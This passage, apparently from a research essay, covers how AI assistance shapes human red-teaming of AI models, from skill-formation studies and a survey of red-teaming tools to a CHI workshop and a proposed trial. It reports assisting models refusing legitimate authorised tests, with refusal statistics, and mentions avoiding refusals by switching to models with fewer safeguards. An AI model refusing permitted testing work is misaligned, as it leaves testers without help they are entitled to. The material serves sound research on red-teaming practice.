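P10 distinguished between looking for weaknesses to deliberate attacks and looking for what can go wrong in everyday use. A strange prompt may be fine for the first purpose but misleading for the second. A dial between realistic and provocative prompts would work only if the tool could recognise a realistic prompt. A model that makes group members sound like outsiders is unlikely to do that well, and people from the group would be better judges.

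Speed can also conflict with learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then take a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where the researchers worked, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, and the gap was largest on finding errors in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

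Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six styles of use. In three of them, people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. People chose their own style, so stronger learners may simply have chosen better ones.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people requested more help when it cost them less. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone, although how much they kept reasoning on their own mattered more than how often they asked. Neither experiment involved red-teaming, but both suggest asking newcomers to write their own attack before they see a suggestion. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) describes a system for testing image generators, Seed2Harvest,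 that follows this order. People write the first prompts, and the system expands them. An expert with a release deadline, however, might reasonably prefer to see suggestions immediately.

A third conflict arises when the assisting model refuses to help with a legitimate test. Letting users state that they have permission may not work. In the data that Campbell and colleagues analysed, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Removing the mention from the first group reduced its refusal rate to 13.7%. Newer models may respond differently, but anyone can claim to have permission, so there is some reason to doubt such claims.

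AI companies can also vet users in advance. OpenAI offers approved users fewer refusals for authorised cybersecurity work, although it described an earlier version of the programme as keeping some safeguards and refusals. A cybersecurity programme doesn't obviously help someone testing for hate speech or bad advice about self-harm. Vetting users also lets the vendor decide who can test. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its Mythos Preview model.

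Teams can avoid an AI assistant's refusals by using an openly available model with fewer safeguards, but so can people who want to cause harm. Whichever model a tool uses, it should record any refusals and mark those topics as untested.

### What existing tools offer

A survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. Eighteen can run tests directly on a target model. The other five only assist the tester, for example by generating prompts, as Amplio does. The survey includes tools identified through contact with red-teamers, so they may not represent the whole field.

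CSET's main argument is that every tool has a built-in *threat model*, a set of assumptions about the system, the people using it and the harm that could result. A tool that hides malicious instructions in emails, for instance, can't show whether an assistant might destroy files when nobody is attacking it.

The survey makes four observations about how tools differ:

| Feature | What CSET found | Consequence for the tester |
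|---|---|---|
| Structure | Some tools run a fixed set of tests; others provide a framework for custom ones | Fixed tests are convenient, but a framework requires the team's own data and code |
| Generative AI | More than half of the 18 testing tools use AI to score responses | Scoring is fast, but the tools' documentation doesn't discuss its reliability |
| Interface | Tools use graphical screens, text commands or code libraries | People who can't program have fewer tools and less control |
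| Output | Most results are detailed logs or summary numbers | Logs can be overwhelming, while summaries hide differences between responses |

NVIDIA's Garak is a tool with fixed tests. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework, so a team could add its own risk categories, but somebody would have to write the code. That excludes many of the policy analysts and subject experts whose knowledge the proposals are meant to use.

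The clearest gap is in human scoring. CSET's survey found no tool with explicit infrastructure for it, so a team that wants people to check uncertain verdicts will probably have to build it. Logs already contain much of the information needed for provenance and coverage maps, and presenting it clearly may be easier than adding human review. The survey describes features and doesn't measure how well any tool works.

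### The CHI 2026 workshop

Researchers and practitioners met to discuss some of these gaps at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, in Barcelona on 14 April 2026. The organisers came from universities, Google, Microsoft and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Their summary, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), describes two threads. "Vision" was to set goals and principles for effective, humane red-teaming. "Build" was to identify opportunities for practical support, including libraries of scenarios, role prompts for red-teamers, and ways to calibrate automated methods against human expertise.

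Practitioners could apply to attend by answering short questions instead of submitting a paper, which made it easier for working red-teamers to take part. In one application, *Statement of Interest*, Han and E argued for treating red-teaming as a way to learn, with feedback, time for reflection and gradually harder tasks. Most tools designed for speed include none of these.

As of late May 2026, the workshop's website, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (HEARTS, 2026), gave the workshop's aims and a list of accepted participants, but no results. No scenario library or calibration method from the workshop appears to have been published since.

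### A trial that could show whether a tool helps

Suppose researchers want to know whether AI suggestions help practitioners. They randomly divide 64 people into two groups. Both groups use the same target model, risk categories and interface, except that the interface offers suggestions to only one group.

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and first skill test | No suggestions | No suggestions |
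| First session, 60 minutes | Suggestions | No suggestions |
| Second skill test, a week later | No suggestions | No suggestions |
| Second session, 60 minutes | No suggestions | Suggestions |

The second skill test comes between the sessions, when only group A has used the suggestions. Testing skill only at the end would not be fair, even with random order, because by then everyone would have used them. Each session needs a different set of ten scenarios, and half of each group should start with each set. The hour includes time spent waiting for and reading suggestions.

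Researchers testing a red-teaming tool should balance the trial groups by experience with both red-teaming and AI. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), security novices who were skilled with AI scored competitively, while people with moderate security experience but little AI experience solved few challenges. If the groups are unbalanced, researchers could mistake such a difference for an effect of the tool.

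#### Scoring harm without knowing the method

Three people score every response without knowing who wrote the prompt, whether the writer had AI suggestions, or how a judge model rated the response. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of AI models that process speech, used similar precautions when people labelled 500 responses. Its judge model had wrongly flagged 43 safe responses and missed only three unsafe ones. If AI-assisted prompts led to more of these false alarms, automated scoring would overstate how much the suggestions help.

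The scorers separately record compliance, accuracy and harm in context. AI-written prompts may have a recognisable style, so the researchers also ask scorers to guess which method produced each prompt. If the guesses are much better than chance, the scoring wasn't really blind.

This takes many hours of scoring. If people send an average of 20 prompts without suggestions and 40 with them, there will be 3,840 responses. At a minute per response, three scorers would need 192 hours in total, and the researchers would have to spread the work out to limit distress.

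#### Three separate results

The main measure of success is the number of scenarios in which a person gets at least one response that the scorers confirm as harmful. To measure diversity, people who don't know which method was used label each prompt's risk category and attack strategy. The researchers then count the different combinations of the two in ten randomly chosen prompts per person, so that writing more prompts doesn't automatically raise the score. They repeat the count for randomly assembled teams of four, using ten prompts from each member.

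In the skill tests, people work through new scenarios without AI help. They also have to identify unfamiliar kinds of harmful response, because someone could become better at writing attacks without becoming better at recognising harm.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Measure | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with confirmed harm, out of 10 | 6 | 4 |
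| Combinations in one person's ten prompts | 5 | 4 |
| Combinations in a team's 40 prompts | 11 | 13 |
| Skill test a week later, out of 10 | 5 | 6 |

A company that needs one person to do a quick check before a release would have good reason to use this tool. A large team might give it to only some members, and a manager training newcomers might limit its use.

The researchers should choose the main measure before the trial starts, so they can't pick whichever result looks best. They should also analyse the first session separately, because group A may carry ideas from the suggestions into its unaided session.

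With 32 people per group, the trial would have a little over an 80% chance of detecting a loss of skill as large as the 0.74 standard deviations Shen and Tamkin found. Detecting a loss of 0.5 standard deviations with similar reliability would take about 64 people per group. Deng and colleagues found it extremely difficult to recruit even 11 experienced practitioners, so several companies would probably have to take part. One hour with a tool can't show what happens after months of daily use, so the companies could also keep the groups separate for longer and repeat the skill test after six months.
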